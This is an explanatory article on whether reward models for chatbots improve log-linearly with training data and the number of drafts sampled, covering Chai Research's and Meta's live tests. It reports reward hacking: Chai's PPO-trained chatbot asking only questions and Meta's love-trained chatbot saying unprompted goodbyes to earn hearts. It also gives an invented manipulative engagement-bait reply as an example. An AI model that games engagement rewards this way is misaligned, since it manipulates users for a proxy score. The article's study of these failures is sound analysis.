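# How reliable are industry claims that reward models improve log-linearly with data and sampling?

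## Reward models, best-of-N sampling and the log-linear claim

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores how good a chatbot's reply is. Developers train it on human choices or behaviour. They use its scores to adjust the chatbot, or to pick the best of several draft replies to show the user. Reward models are a core part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that became widely known with ChatGPT.

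Some companies that run chatbots report that their product improves by the same amount each time they multiply the reward model's training data, or the number of drafts, by the same factor. Chai Research, whose app lets people talk with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, claims in a blog post that this "log-linear relationship" holds for both the size of the reward model's data set and the number of drafts. A company that believes the claim will expect more data to keep improving its product for as long as it can afford to collect more.

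### How developers train a reward model

The standard recipe starts from pairs. An annotator sees a conversation with two candidate replies and marks the better one. To turn these choices into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the method in a few steps. Each reply has a hidden strength p, and a judge picks reply i over reply j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e^r, where r is the reply's score, gives

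P(i beats j) = σ(r_i − r_j), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Developers then adjust the reward model until the annotators' actual choices come out as probable as possible. In practice they minimise the Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

If the model gives both replies the same score, the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen reply scores two points higher, the probability rises to 88% and the loss drops to 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the two scores towards the right order.

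The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score would change no prediction, so a score of 3.2 has no meaning by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep-learning theory, accordingly recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on unseen pairs, its calibration and its downstream effects. The method assumes that one number can capture what people prefer, that preferences are never circular and that annotators do not differ systematically. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that real choices often break these assumptions.

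*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) is the paper behind Chai's blog post. Annotators are slow and expensive, so the paper replaces them with pseudo-labels, which are training labels derived from user behaviour. One rule marks a reply as engaging if the user went on to send at least a set number of further messages. Another marks a reply as bad if the user pressed the button to regenerate it. The reward model is then an ordinary classifier that outputs a probability u that the label is positive. Its loss is −ln u when the label is positive and −ln(1 − u) when it is negative.

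Pseudo-labels are abundant. Chai Research counted more than 70 million replies a day, and users regenerated about a fifth of them, so regeneration alone produced about 14 million labels a day. The labels are also noisy, because people stop writing when they are interrupted as well as when the bot is dull. Each label covers a single reply, with no alternative reply to the same message for comparison. A classifier can therefore predict the labels quite well just by recognising conversations that were already going well, which doesn't help it choose between two replies to the same message.

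*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta used both kinds of training data to develop its character chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained Bradley–Terry models on annotators' choices and trained classifiers on user signals, such as whether the user writes again within ten minutes. It made the annotators' preferences the main reward because the user signals stayed noisy even after extensive filtering.

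### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling is the simplest way to use a finished reward model. The chatbot generates N replies to the same message, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the highest-scoring reply. The chatbot does not change, unlike in what Lambert calls rejection sampling, where developers then retrain it on the highest-scoring replies. Best-of-N takes extra computation because the system must generate N replies for every one it shows.

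Suppose a user writes that work was terrible today. A reward model trained on pseudo-labels gives four drafts these probabilities that the user will write again:

| Draft reply | Score |
|---|---|
| "Oh no, what happened?" | 0.7 |
| "Tomorrow is another day." | 0.3 |
| "Was it your boss again?" | 0.5 |
| "I am sorry to hear that." | 0.2 |

With N = 4, the user sees "Oh no, what happened?". Without a reward model, the user would get one of the four drafts at random, with an average score of 0.43. Picking the best of two random drafts raises the average to 0.57, the best of three to 0.65 and the best of four to 0.70. Each extra draft adds less than the one before it, but going from one draft to two adds 0.14 and going from two to four adds 0.13. These gains are almost equal, and "log-linear" means equal gains per doubling. The four scores are invented, so they aren't evidence about real chatbots.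 They are also probabilities, so they can't exceed 1 however many drafts are sampled.

Heavier selection moves the visible replies further from what the chatbot would normally write. Researchers measure that distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each selected reply, they divide its probability under best-of-N by its probability under the original model. The KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of this ratio, in units of nats. The standard formula needs only N:

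KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

This comes to 0.64 nats for N = 4, 1.84 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. Once N is large, each tenfold increase adds about 2.3 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound, though the literature had long treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As N grows, the formula increases without limit, but the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula is close when the same reply is unlikely to appear twice among the N drafts. That is a reasonable assumption for replies of a few sentences and small N, but less so for a model that gives the same short reply half the time.

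### What the score stands for

The reward model's output is a proxy reward, the score that the system optimises. The gold reward is the score that represents the real goal. In the example above, a draft such as "I know a secret about you, write back and I'll tell" might well score 0.9 from a reward model trained on continued chats, regardless of what the user thinks of it an hour later.

Over-optimisation is the range in which raising the proxy reward lowers the gold reward. It is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, could observe it directly because they used a large reward model in place of human judges, which gave them the gold score of every reply. Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well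 on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. Under over-optimisation, the proxy score improves on new examples too, but the proxy is not quite the right measure.

In a live product nobody has the gold score. Companies fall back on what users do, and they compare versions with an A/B test, a live experiment that assigns users at random to two versions of a product. Random assignment balances everything else that might affect the outcome. Apart from chance, the change to the product is then the only explanation for a difference between the groups, as *Bias Variance Tradeoff in Analysis of Online Controlled Experiments* (2020) explains. Companies usually report the result as lift:

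lift = 100 × (test group's average / control group's average − 1).

Two metrics recur in the chatbot reports. Mean conversation length (MCL) is the average number of user messages per chat session. Retention is the share of new users still active a given number of days after joining, usually 30. Lift is the relative change in a metric, so a small gain can produce a large lift when the starting value is small. If retention rises from 10% to 13%, the lift is 30%, though only three more users in every hundred have stayed.

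A third figure, the win rate, is how often a judge prefers a new model's reply to the old model's. It can be measured without users. The judge can be a person or a reward model, and if it is a reward model, the win rate is another form of the proxy reward.

User behaviour in an A/B test is better evidence than a reward model's score, but it is still a proxy. Chai Research treats retention as the goal and uses conversation length to approximate it, because retention takes a month to measure and a bad model would annoy users for that month. Neither metric measures whether people who stay are better off.

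### The line and its appeal

A log-linear gain rises by the same amount each time the input is multiplied by the same factor. The formula is gain = a + b × log₁₀(x), where x is the number of training rows or drafts and b is the slope. Irvine and colleagues fitted a slope of 11.4 points of lift per tenfold increase for conversation length. At a similar slope of 11, going from 1 million to 10 million rows adds 11 points, and going from 10 million to 100 million adds another 11. The second step takes 90 million extra rows rather than 9 million, so each extra row adds a tenth as much on average. Doubling the data adds 3.3 points at any scale.

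This relationship appears as a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic horizontal axis, which makes it look like steady progress. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, argues that such a chart makes the progress look better than it is, because costs must grow exponentially to keep the gains constant. Ord also notes that the terminology is inconsistent. Chart-makers call this kind of plot "linear-log" and use "log-linear" for one with a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a straight line means exponential growth. The industry reports use "log-linear" for the slower, logarithmic growth.

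Diminishing returns still attract investment partly because they are predictable. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources spent on it, and that one can apparently "spend arbitrary amounts of money" and still get predictable gains. His case for ever larger investment also depends on his claim that the economic value of each equal step in intelligence rises super-exponentially. Without some such growth in value, logarithmic returns would eventually stop justifying more spending. No one has shown that equal steps in conversation length grow in value like that.

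The log-linear claim also appeals to chatbot companies because pseudo-labels are a by-product of use, so collecting ten times more data may cost little. Irvine and colleagues hoped for a "data fly-wheel", in which new conversations keep improving both the chatbot and the reward model. If the trend holds, the company with the most users gets the best reward model, which gives investors a reason to pay for growth. Irvine and colleagues wrote that their own reward model's performance had not yet saturated and that more data should improve it further.

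Taken literally, though, the formula is a strong claim because it has no ceiling. Retention and win rates cannot exceed 100%, and Beirami and colleagues proved a tighter limit for best-of-N. Its win rate against a single draft from the same model can be at most N/(N + 1), which is 80% for N = 4 and 94% for N = 16, so raising N beyond 16 can add less than six points to that limit. Conversation length has no arithmetical limit, but it is limited by the hours in a day. A log-linear gain in any of these metrics can therefore hold only over some range, and a report is useful to outsiders to the extent that it shows where that range ends.

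### Three questions for any report

A log-linear claim raises three questions that need different evidence: whether the change helped, whether the gain follows the stated curve, and whether the curve continues beyond the data.

One sound A/B test can establish that a reward model helped, at least on the metric measured and for the users tested, if users with the model write more than users without it by a margin well beyond chance. But that single comparison can't show whether the improvement is log-linear in data or sampling.

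To establish the shape of the curve, a company needs measurements at several settings over a wide range, and they must be more precise than one might expect. Suppose it measures lift at 1, 10 and 100 million rows, each with an independent standard error of 1.4 points. A gain of 11 points per step is clearly larger than the noise. But to check that the line is straight, the company has to compare the two gains, and the standard error of their difference is 3.4 points. Gains of 11 and 11 would be hard to tell from gains of 11 and 6, even though the second pair would mean the curve is flattening fast.

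Even a perfect fit leaves open what happens further out. Imagine that the true relationship is an S-curve on the logarithmic axis, with a ceiling of 60 points of lift and its midpoint at about 3 million rows:

| Training rows | Lift (points) | Gain from the last tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 million | 18.6 | – |
| 3.2 million | 30.0 | 11.4 |
| 32 million | 41.4 | 11.4 |
| 320 million | 49.9 | 8.5 |
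| 3.2 billion | 55.0 | 5.1 |

A company whose data ended at 32 million rows would see equal gains at each step and could honestly report a log-linear gain that had not saturated. It would forecast 64 points at 3.2 billion rows, which is above a ceiling it could not detect from its data.

The remedy is to fix the formula before collecting data far beyond the range used to fit it. In their simulated setting, Gao and colleagues chose a curve for the gold reward using best-of-N experiments with up to 1,000 drafts (about 6 nats of KL divergence), and only then tested its prediction with up to 60,000 drafts (about 10 nats). A chatbot company could do the same with data by publishing its fitted line before training on ten times as many rows.

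## Chai Research's live tests of reward data and sampling

Irvine and colleagues published enough slopes, standard errors and tables of results for an outsider to check both of Chai's log-linear claims, although they did not publish a forecast and then test it. The first version of their paper, posted in March 2023, is more useful than the current version because it contains details that were later removed.

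The models in Chai Research's 2023 tests are long out of date, but the method is still in use, so the tests are still worth judging. The chatbot was GPT-J 6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and the reward models were versions of GPT-2 with 124 million to 1.5 billion. Chai Research's *AI Post Training*, a page of company news, now names DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, as the base model. In Latent Space's interview *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chai AI with >1.4m DAU*, Chai's chief executive William Beauchamp said that the app drafts 16 replies to each message and uses a reward model to pick one. Chai Research's *Applied Research* still lists "rejection sampling", the company's name for best-of-N, among its core techniques.

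### How Chai ran the tests

Chai first trained GPT-J on novels and other literature, because training on ordinary conversations had made its replies bland. For the reward models, it collected 50 million rows of data, each a partial conversation ending with a chatbot reply, and recorded what the user did next. Chai says conversations average about 11 replies, so one conversation can supply 11 overlapping rows, and 48 million rows may represent fewer than 5 million separate conversations.

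Chai measured conversation length in separate random groups drawn from its new and existing users. One group used the chatbot without a reward model. The others used the same chatbot with a reward model, which normally chose among four drafts. Chai tracked their conversations for 12 hours, or longer if a group had produced fewer than 20,000 sessions. Users and their habits change with the hour and the season, so Irvine and colleagues report only the improvement over the group without a reward model in the same test.

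A few very long chats can dominate an average of this kind. On one day in October 2022, half of Chai's 531,044 conversations had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. Irvine and colleagues therefore excluded conversations of more than 100 messages from MCL. This makes the metric steadier, but it no longer measures any effect on the longest chats, and a chat that grows from 95 messages to 105 drops out of the average.

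Chai ran the longer retention test only on reward models that had beaten the previous best on conversation length. It put at least 10,000 new users in each group, kept each group on the same chatbot, and recorded who came back over 30 days.

### The data curve

For the data curve, Irvine and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, the 124-million-parameter version, to predict whether the user would write again. They varied the number of rows and fitted this formula to the lift in MCL:

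lift = 11.44 × log₁₀(rows) − 50.30 + 14.01 × s.

Here s is 1 for reward models trained on 6 million rows or more and 0 for the rest. The standard errors are 0.95 for the slope, 5.51 for the constant and 1.79 for the 14-point jump. The measurements came from three separate A/B tests:

| Rows in the A/B test | Fitted lift from data alone | Fitted lift with the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 62,000 to 1 million | 4.5% to 18.3% | – |
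| 1 million to 4 million | 18.3% to 25.2% | – |
| 6 million to 48 million | 27.2% to 37.6% | 41.3% to 51.6% |

By this formula, increasing the data from 62,000 rows to 24 million raises the lift from about 4% to 34%. The lift of about 50% at the top of the chart also requires the jump.

The current version of the paper attributes the jump to a change of input format. The first version describes two changes. The reward model read the last 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) of the conversation instead of the last three exchanges, and it had to predict whether the user would send at least two more messages instead of one. The researchers made the label stricter after a brief trial of PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that alters the chatbot itself to raise its reward. The trial showed that a chatbot could score highly under the one-message label by asking nothing but questions, because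 a question makes a reply very likely.

Both changes were introduced in the test on 6 to 48 million rows, and no reward model in that test used the old settings. Other differences between the tests, such as the users or the time of year, may therefore have contributed to the 14 points. To separate these causes, Chai would have had to test the old and new settings side by side on the same number of rows.

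Chai's other tests of the two settings, the context window and the label, don't establish whether changing them mattered. Reading 256 tokens beat reading 128 by 2.65 ± 1.30 points, and going up to 512 made almost no difference (−0.11 ± 1.28). Predicting four further messages did slightly worse than predicting two (−1.55 ± 1.24). In its blog post, Chai Research calls the improvement from tuning the context window "very marginal" and says the same of the label. But the company reports no test of 256 tokens against the old format of three exchanges, so that switch may still have mattered.

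Formatting certainly affected an earlier result. GPT-2 took an input of 1,024 tokens, and most excerpts were shorter, so the developers filled the rest with blanks. A reward model trained on 90,000 rows had no effect on MCL with the blanks on the left (−0.63 ± 1.41%), but raised it by 10.50 ± 1.46% with the blanks on the right. Moving the blanks raised MCL by about as much as using ten times more data. This makes the paper's explanation of the jump more believable, but it also shows that an engineering fix can easily be mistaken for a gain from scale when a company changes both at once.

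The jump also weakens the test of the line's shape. Because the formula can shift the points from 6 to 48 million rows up or down freely, only their slope can show whether the curve had started to bend by then. Most of the lifts that Irvine and colleagues print for comparable tests have standard errors of about 1.4 points. Four measurements with that error over an eightfold range give the slope a standard error of about 2.1 points per tenfold increase. A slope of 11.4 would be easy to tell from zero but hard to tell from 8, so the curve could have lost almost a third of its steepness at the top of the range without being detected.

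The evidence that more data helped is much stronger. If each measurement had an error of 1.4 points, the standard error of the overall slope would be 0.8, close to the reported 0.95. Fitting a separate intercept for each of the three tests raises the standard error only to 1.1, so the slope is still about ten standard errors above zero.

A separate test with a larger reward model and a different label points the same way. Here Irvine and colleagues trained GPT-2 large to predict whether the user would regenerate the reply:

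| Training rows | Lift in MCL |
|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 8.58 ± 1.41% |
| 3 million | 9.00 ± 1.40% |
| 6 million | 15.98 ± 1.45% |
| 12 million | 20.59 ± 1.48% |

The fitted slope is 14.2 ± 3.1 points per tenfold increase, which agrees with 11.4 within the error. The three doublings added 0.4, 7.0 and 4.6 points, each with an error of about 2 points. These gains are compatible with equal steps, but also with many other patterns.

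The line must be wrong for small datasets. It crosses zero at about 25,000 rows, and at 10,000 rows it predicts that a reward model would shorten conversations by 4.5%. A reward model that has learned nothing picks drafts more or less at random, which should not change conversation length, so the true curve probably flattens near zero. The company's blog post gives the range of its data as roughly 10,000 to 60 million rows, while the paper gives 62,000 to 48 million.

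Chai Research still makes strong claims of this type, saying on its news page that a tenfold increase in computing power for reinforcement learning shows that scaling laws "do not plateau". A single tenfold increase can show only that a plateau has not arrived yet. When asked about scaling laws in the Latent Space interview, Beauchamp replied, "I think everything's an S-curve," which suggests he expects a plateau eventually.

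### The sampling curve

For the sampling test, Irvine and colleagues kept the reward model fixed and changed the number of drafts. In the first version of the paper, going from 4 drafts to 8 raised MCL by 6.54 ± 1.35%, and going from 8 to 16 raised it by another 6.90 ± 1.32%. In the current version, 6.90 ± 1.32% is instead the gain from 4 to 8, and the gain from 4 to 16 is 13.62%. In both versions, each doubling adds between 6.5 and 7 points.

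The two equal steps fit a log-linear relationship, but there are only two of them. Both also depend on the result for the group with 8 drafts, so if that group happened to chat a little more than usual, the first step would look too large and the second too small. Allowing for this, the difference between the two steps has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the results would not be surprising if the true gains were 8.5 points and then 5.

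The paper assumes that the gain is proportional to the logarithm of the number of drafts. Under that assumption, each doubling adds 6.72 ± 0.89%. The blog post states the assumption as a finding: "There is a log-linear relationship between performance and the number of samples".

Chai Research tested no more than 16 drafts, explaining that 32 or more would have made replies too slow. It still extended the trend line to about 88 drafts, more than five times the largest number tested, to estimate where the extra delay would cancel the benefit of another doubling.

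With one draft there is nothing to choose from, so the lift over the plain chatbot is zero by definition. If the line held from there, with every doubling adding 6.7 points, four drafts would produce a lift of 13.4%. In Chai's other tests of GPT-2 small with four drafts and a 256-token window, the lift was usually at least twice that: 28% in one, 37% in another, and between 41% and 52% on the fitted data curve. The labels and dates differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the first two doublings brought far more than the next two, and that the gain per doubling was already shrinking before the tested range began.

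### The size of the reward model

Irvine and colleagues also varied the reward model's size by training four versions of GPT-2 on the same 12 million rows. They labeled a row positive only if the user sent at least two more messages and did not regenerate the reply.

| Parameters | Lift in MCL |
|---|---|
| 124 million | 27.95 ± 1.29% |
| 355 million | 29.68 ± 1.30% |
| 774 million | 32.95 ± 1.32% |
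| 1.5 billion | 32.82 ± 1.31% |

A straight line fitted to these points rises by 5.0 points per tenfold increase in parameters. The largest model did no better than the one half its size, with a measured change of −0.1 points. But the line predicts a gain of only 1.4 points for that step, and the error on the measured change is almost 2 points, so the table can't show whether the curve had levelled off.

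The authors conclude from the slopes of 11.4 and 5.0 that ten times more data is more than twice as effective as a reward model ten times larger. The slopes come from different tests with different labels, and with realistic errors their ratio is 2.3 ± 0.8. Data probably did help more, but "more than twice" is too precise. Adding data was also the easier choice in practice, because Chai's labels cost almost nothing, while a larger reward model needs more compute to score every draft. The company kept its production reward models between 82 and 355 million parameters.

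### How large the errors really are

After the size test, Irvine and colleagues retested the smallest of the four reward models with their own chatbot and with Pygmalion, a version of GPT-J that other developers had trained for conversation. On their own chatbot, the lift was 36.87 ± 2.89%. In the size test, it had been 27.95 ± 1.29% with the same reward model and, as far as the paper shows, the same chatbot.

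The two lifts differ by 8.9 points, with a standard error of 3.2. If the true lift had been the same both times, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 200 attempts. More likely, the lift changes with the users, the season or the state of the app. The reported errors cover only chance differences from assigning users within one test, not the variation between tests, which here was nearly as large as the benefit of ten times more data. That variation could affect any result that combines tests, including the 14-point jump and the comparison between data and model size.

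Some of the errors are also too small for a more mechanical reason. The Pygmalion test produced three lifts over the authors' own chatbot without a reward model:

| Version | Lift in MCL |
|---|---|
| Pygmalion alone | 16.40 ± 2.71% |
| Own chatbot with the reward model | 36.87 ± 2.89% |
| Pygmalion with the reward model | 54.33 ± 3.08% |

Irvine and colleagues assumed that the two improvements add up, and estimated 16.71 ± 0.48 points for Pygmalion and 37.22 ± 0.50 for the reward model. It is unclear how three measurements with errors of about 2.9 points each could produce estimates with errors of about 0.5.

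The likely cause is a default setting in the software. The authors did their data-curve fit with SciPy, a free library for scientific computing. According to the SciPy manual, its curve-fitting routine treats the user's errors only as relative weights unless told otherwise. It then rescales them to match the scatter of the points around the fitted curve. That can work well with many points. Here there were three points and two unknowns, which leaves a single discrepancy from which to judge the noise. The separate lifts of 16.40 and 36.87 add up to 53.27, and the measured combination was 54.33, so the discrepancy was 1.06 points. Given the errors of the three measurements, a typical discrepancy would be

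√(2.71² + 2.89² + 3.08²) = 5.0 points.

The three numbers happened to agree about five times more closely than expected, and the routine shrank the errors by the same factor. Repeating the calculation with that rescaling gives exactly the printed ±0.48 and ±0.50. Without it, the errors are ±2.3 and ±2.4.

The reward model's effect is still more than 15 standard errors from zero, so the main result holds. The assumption that the improvements are additive is less certain. If they multiplied instead, the combined lift would be 59.3%, and the measured 54.3% is within one standard error of that too.

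The slope for reward-model size has the same flaw. Its printed error of 1.1 matches the scatter of the four points around the line, while the points' own errors imply 1.6. The setting can also make the printed error larger. In the test with regenerated replies, the points were more scattered than their own errors would predict, and the printed error on the slope is 3.1 rather than the 2.1 those errors imply.

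### A third log-linear line

The paper's retention chart also has straight lines on a logarithmic axis, but its horizontal axis is the number of days since the user joined. The caption describes the fitted lines as log-linear and presents them as linking better reward models to better retention. Each line follows a single reward model, with the same training data and number of drafts throughout. The chart is therefore evidence about how the benefit develops over a month, not about what happens when a company adds data or drafts.

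The authors also draw the wrong conclusion from its shape. They infer that the share of users who stay decays exponentially and that a reward model slows the decay. Suppose that retention on day k really is A × e^(−ak) in the test group and C × e^(−ck) in the control group. Dividing one by the other gives

(A/C) × e^((c − a)k).

The logarithm of this ratio increases linearly with k, the number of days. If k were plotted on a logarithmic axis, the lift would stay low for most of the chart and then rise steeply.

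Now suppose that retention follows a power law, A × k^(−a) in the test group and C × k^(−c) in the control group. The ratio becomes

(A/C) × k^(c − a),

and its logarithm rises in a straight line with ln k. For lifts of up to about 30%, the logarithm of the ratio is close to the lift itself, so the lift is nearly straight on a logarithmic axis. This is the pattern that Irvine and colleagues report. For two groups that start level on day 1 and are 30% apart on day 30, the alternatives look like this:

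| Day | Straight line in log days | Two power laws | Two exponentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 9.7% | 8.8% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 20.3% | 19.4% | 8.5% |
| 20 | 26.4% | 26.0% | 18.8% |
| 30 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |

A ratio can show only how the two groups differ, because anything that affects both equally cancels out. But the ratio of two power laws fits a straight line in log days, while the ratio of two exponentials with different rates does not. The distinction matters after the first month. If the curves in this example continued to day 365, the test group would have 58% more users than the control group under the power laws, and 27 times as many under the exponentials.

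Chai's researchers later switched to a power law. In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) modelled retention as a power of the number of days since joining, and compared chatbots by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the retention ratio against the logarithm of time. They used this method to test "blending", in which the app picks one of three small chatbots at random to write each reply. In 30-day tests with a reported minimum of 10,000 users per group, the blend retained more users than GPT-3.5, a much larger OpenAI model. All three small chatbots already used a reward model to choose their replies, so the result can't show how much reward models contribute. They also estimated that one of the three, Vicuna, would need about a year, twelve times the length of the test, to catch up with the blend's retention.

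Power laws also appear in other businesses. In *Practical Methods for Predicting Customer Retention*, Cherkashin, Sakhadzhi and colleagues (2024) followed people who joined the Russian mobile network T2 in November 2015 for 105 months. They considered power, exponential, logarithmic and linear curves and concluded that a decreasing power function describes retention well, though they warn against relying on it for long-term forecasts. We would expect such a curve because the users most likely to quit leave first, so those who remain are more loyal on average and the rate of loss falls, whereas exponential decay would require a constant rate.

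### The effect of using a reward model at all

The best evidence in the paper needs none of these curves. In the 30-day test, Irvine and colleagues compared users who had a reward model with users who had none, and tried three different labels:

| What the reward model predicted | Lift in day-30 retention |
|---|---|
| The conversation continues | 12.1 ± 4.4% |
| The user does not regenerate the reply | 24.7 ± 4.5% |
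| Both | 30.3 ± 4.5% |

The combined label's lift is nearly seven standard errors above zero, although the labels ranked differently on conversation length. The authors don't report the retention rates behind these lifts. If each group had 10,000 users, standard errors of about 4.5 points would fit a control group with about 12% of users still active on day 30. Larger groups would imply a lower rate. At that 12% rate, a lift of 30% would mean three or four more active users in every hundred.

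The lifts in conversation length are also many standard errors from zero, although no table contains the 70% in the paper's abstract. They vary between tests, but a difference of 9 points is too small to cast doubt on a lift of 28% or 37%. The reward model also worked on a second chatbot, Pygmalion, where adding it raised the lift from 16% to 54%. That increase was about the same as on Chai's own model, though both chatbots were versions of GPT-J.

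Two failed reward models strengthen the case. The model with the blanks on the left had no effect. The other, trained to predict whether a user would give a reply the full four stars, had a lift of only 1.24 ± 2.47%. Models that predicted at least two or at least three stars had lifts of 8.70 ± 2.54% and 9.81 ± 2.57%, respectively. About 84% of ratings were four stars, so the useful information was probably in the few low ones. The failed models scored drafts and selected the best just as the successful ones did, so the gains must depend on what a reward model has learned about replies, not just on generating extra drafts and choosing among them.

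Chai has since moved to quicker tests. Beauchamp told Latent Space that waiting 30 days for retention was "insanely slow", and that the company now tests each new model on about 5,000 users, who rate its replies. Results take around three hours, which lets a small team try at least 100 models a week. But ratings collected within hours can't measure 30-day retention.

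## Later reports from deployed systems at Meta and elsewhere

Since Chai published its live tests of a learned reward, Meta has reported similar tests on its general assistant, character chatbots and advertising tools, and other companies have reported them on coding assistants, a search product and a mental-health chatbot. Most of these companies use the reward to retrain the model, whereas Chai used it to pick among drafts without retraining its chatbot. The newer tests are therefore better evidence on whether learned rewards help real users, and on how they fail, than on whether Chai's two curves hold.

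### Training Meta AI to earn "love" reactions

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart emoji to a reply, which Meta calls a love reaction. About one reply in a thousand gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million logged replies to predict which replies would get a heart. They raised the share of loved replies in the training data to 10% so that the model would see enough of them. Given two new replies, only one of which got a heart, the model scores that one higher about 85% of the time.

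The team chose hearts partly because they correlate with retention. Users whose rate of giving hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, after adjusting for how much they used the chatbot that day. This correlation doesn't show that a chatbot with more hearts would keep more users.

The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama chatbot. All three used a weight of 0.7 on the helpfulness reward and 0.3 on the safety reward, and differed only in the weight on the love score. Meta assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

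| | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift in love reactions | – | 9.7% | 28% |
| 95% interval for the lift | – | 0.7% to 18.7% | 18.7% to 37.4% |
| Average love score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

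Users send about 1,000 hearts per million prompts with the baseline version, and roughly 1,100 and 1,280 with the other two. The intervals treat every prompt as independent, but Meta randomised users, and one user may send dozens of hearts. If this clustering raised the variance by 17% or more, the 9.7% lift would no longer be significant at the 5% level. The 28% lift would remain significant unless the variance were nine times larger.

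The most heavily trained version also began to end conversations for no reason. When a user typed gibberish, it said goodbye on that turn and the next two. Both love-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The cause was the training label, a heart reaction, which people often leave as they sign off. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. Chai's PPO trial had produced the opposite habit, a chatbot that only asked questions.

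Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking (behaviour that exploits flaws in the reward) only in the version with the highest love weight. But in one of their samples, the middle version answers a greeting by thanking the user for the chat and wishing them a wonderful day.

Farewells can't explain most of the increase, though. About two more replies in every hundred contained "bye", and if each was twice as likely as an average reply to earn a heart, they would add only 2 of the 28 points. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, the uses closest to Chai's app.

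The trade-off for the extra love reactions is harder to judge. The researchers write that they maintained helpfulness and safety, but their own scores for both got worse. They report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because the zero point of a Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary. The difference between scores is more useful, and at a gap of 0.25 points, the helpfulness model gives the baseline's reply about a 56% chance of being preferred. The live results cover only love reactions, so they don't show whether users of the more affectionate versions wrote more or came back more often.

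Meta had also checked the reward model against ten earlier chatbots that were not trained to earn love reactions. The model's average score for each chatbot on 10,000 fixed prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in love reactions in A/B tests. With only ten chatbots, the 95% interval is roughly 0.80 to 0.99, but even the lower end is high. A reward model can evidently predict the behaviour it was trained on when nobody is optimising against it. The researchers warn that long-term outcomes such as retention are much harder to predict.

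### Eight live tests of CharacterFlywheel

Meta's character chatbots went through 15 versions, seven of them before the public launch in July 2024. Nie and colleagues tested each of the eight later versions for seven days against the version then in production, usually with 10% of traffic in each group. They report breadth, the average share of days on which a user engaged, and depth, the amount of engagement among users who engaged. The last two columns give the new version's win rate as judged by Meta's reward model, first on prompts from users and then on prompts from internal testing.

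| Version | Breadth lift (95% interval) | Depth lift (95% interval) | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.38% (−1.7 to 1.0) | +3.52% (−0.8 to 8.0) | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | +1.73% (0.7 to 2.8) | +1.38% (−3.0 to 6.0) | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | +2.09% (0.9 to 3.3) | +3.8% (0.4 to 7.3) | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.47% (3.5 to 5.5) | +18.2% (15.8 to 20.7) | 66.5% | 63.7% |
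| V12 | +0.05% (−0.4 to 0.5) | −2.9% (−5.6 to −0.2) | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.12% (1.6 to 2.7) | +19.4% (17.2 to 21.7) | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | +8.8% (6.5 to 11.2) | +11.2% (7.4 to 15.2) | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | +0.41% (−0.1 to 0.9) | +5.0% (4.0 to 6.0) | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Six of the eight versions improved both breadth and depth. The headline figure of seven is correct for each metric taken alone, but breadth fell in V8 and depth fell in V12. For four of the six (V10, V11, V13 and V14), both intervals lie entirely above zero.

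The evidence that Meta's process worked is still strong. The gains in depth for V11 and V13 are both far too large to be chance. Their intervals are also more trustworthy than those for the love reactions, because Nie and colleagues calculated them from each user's weekly total instead of treating each message as a separate observation.

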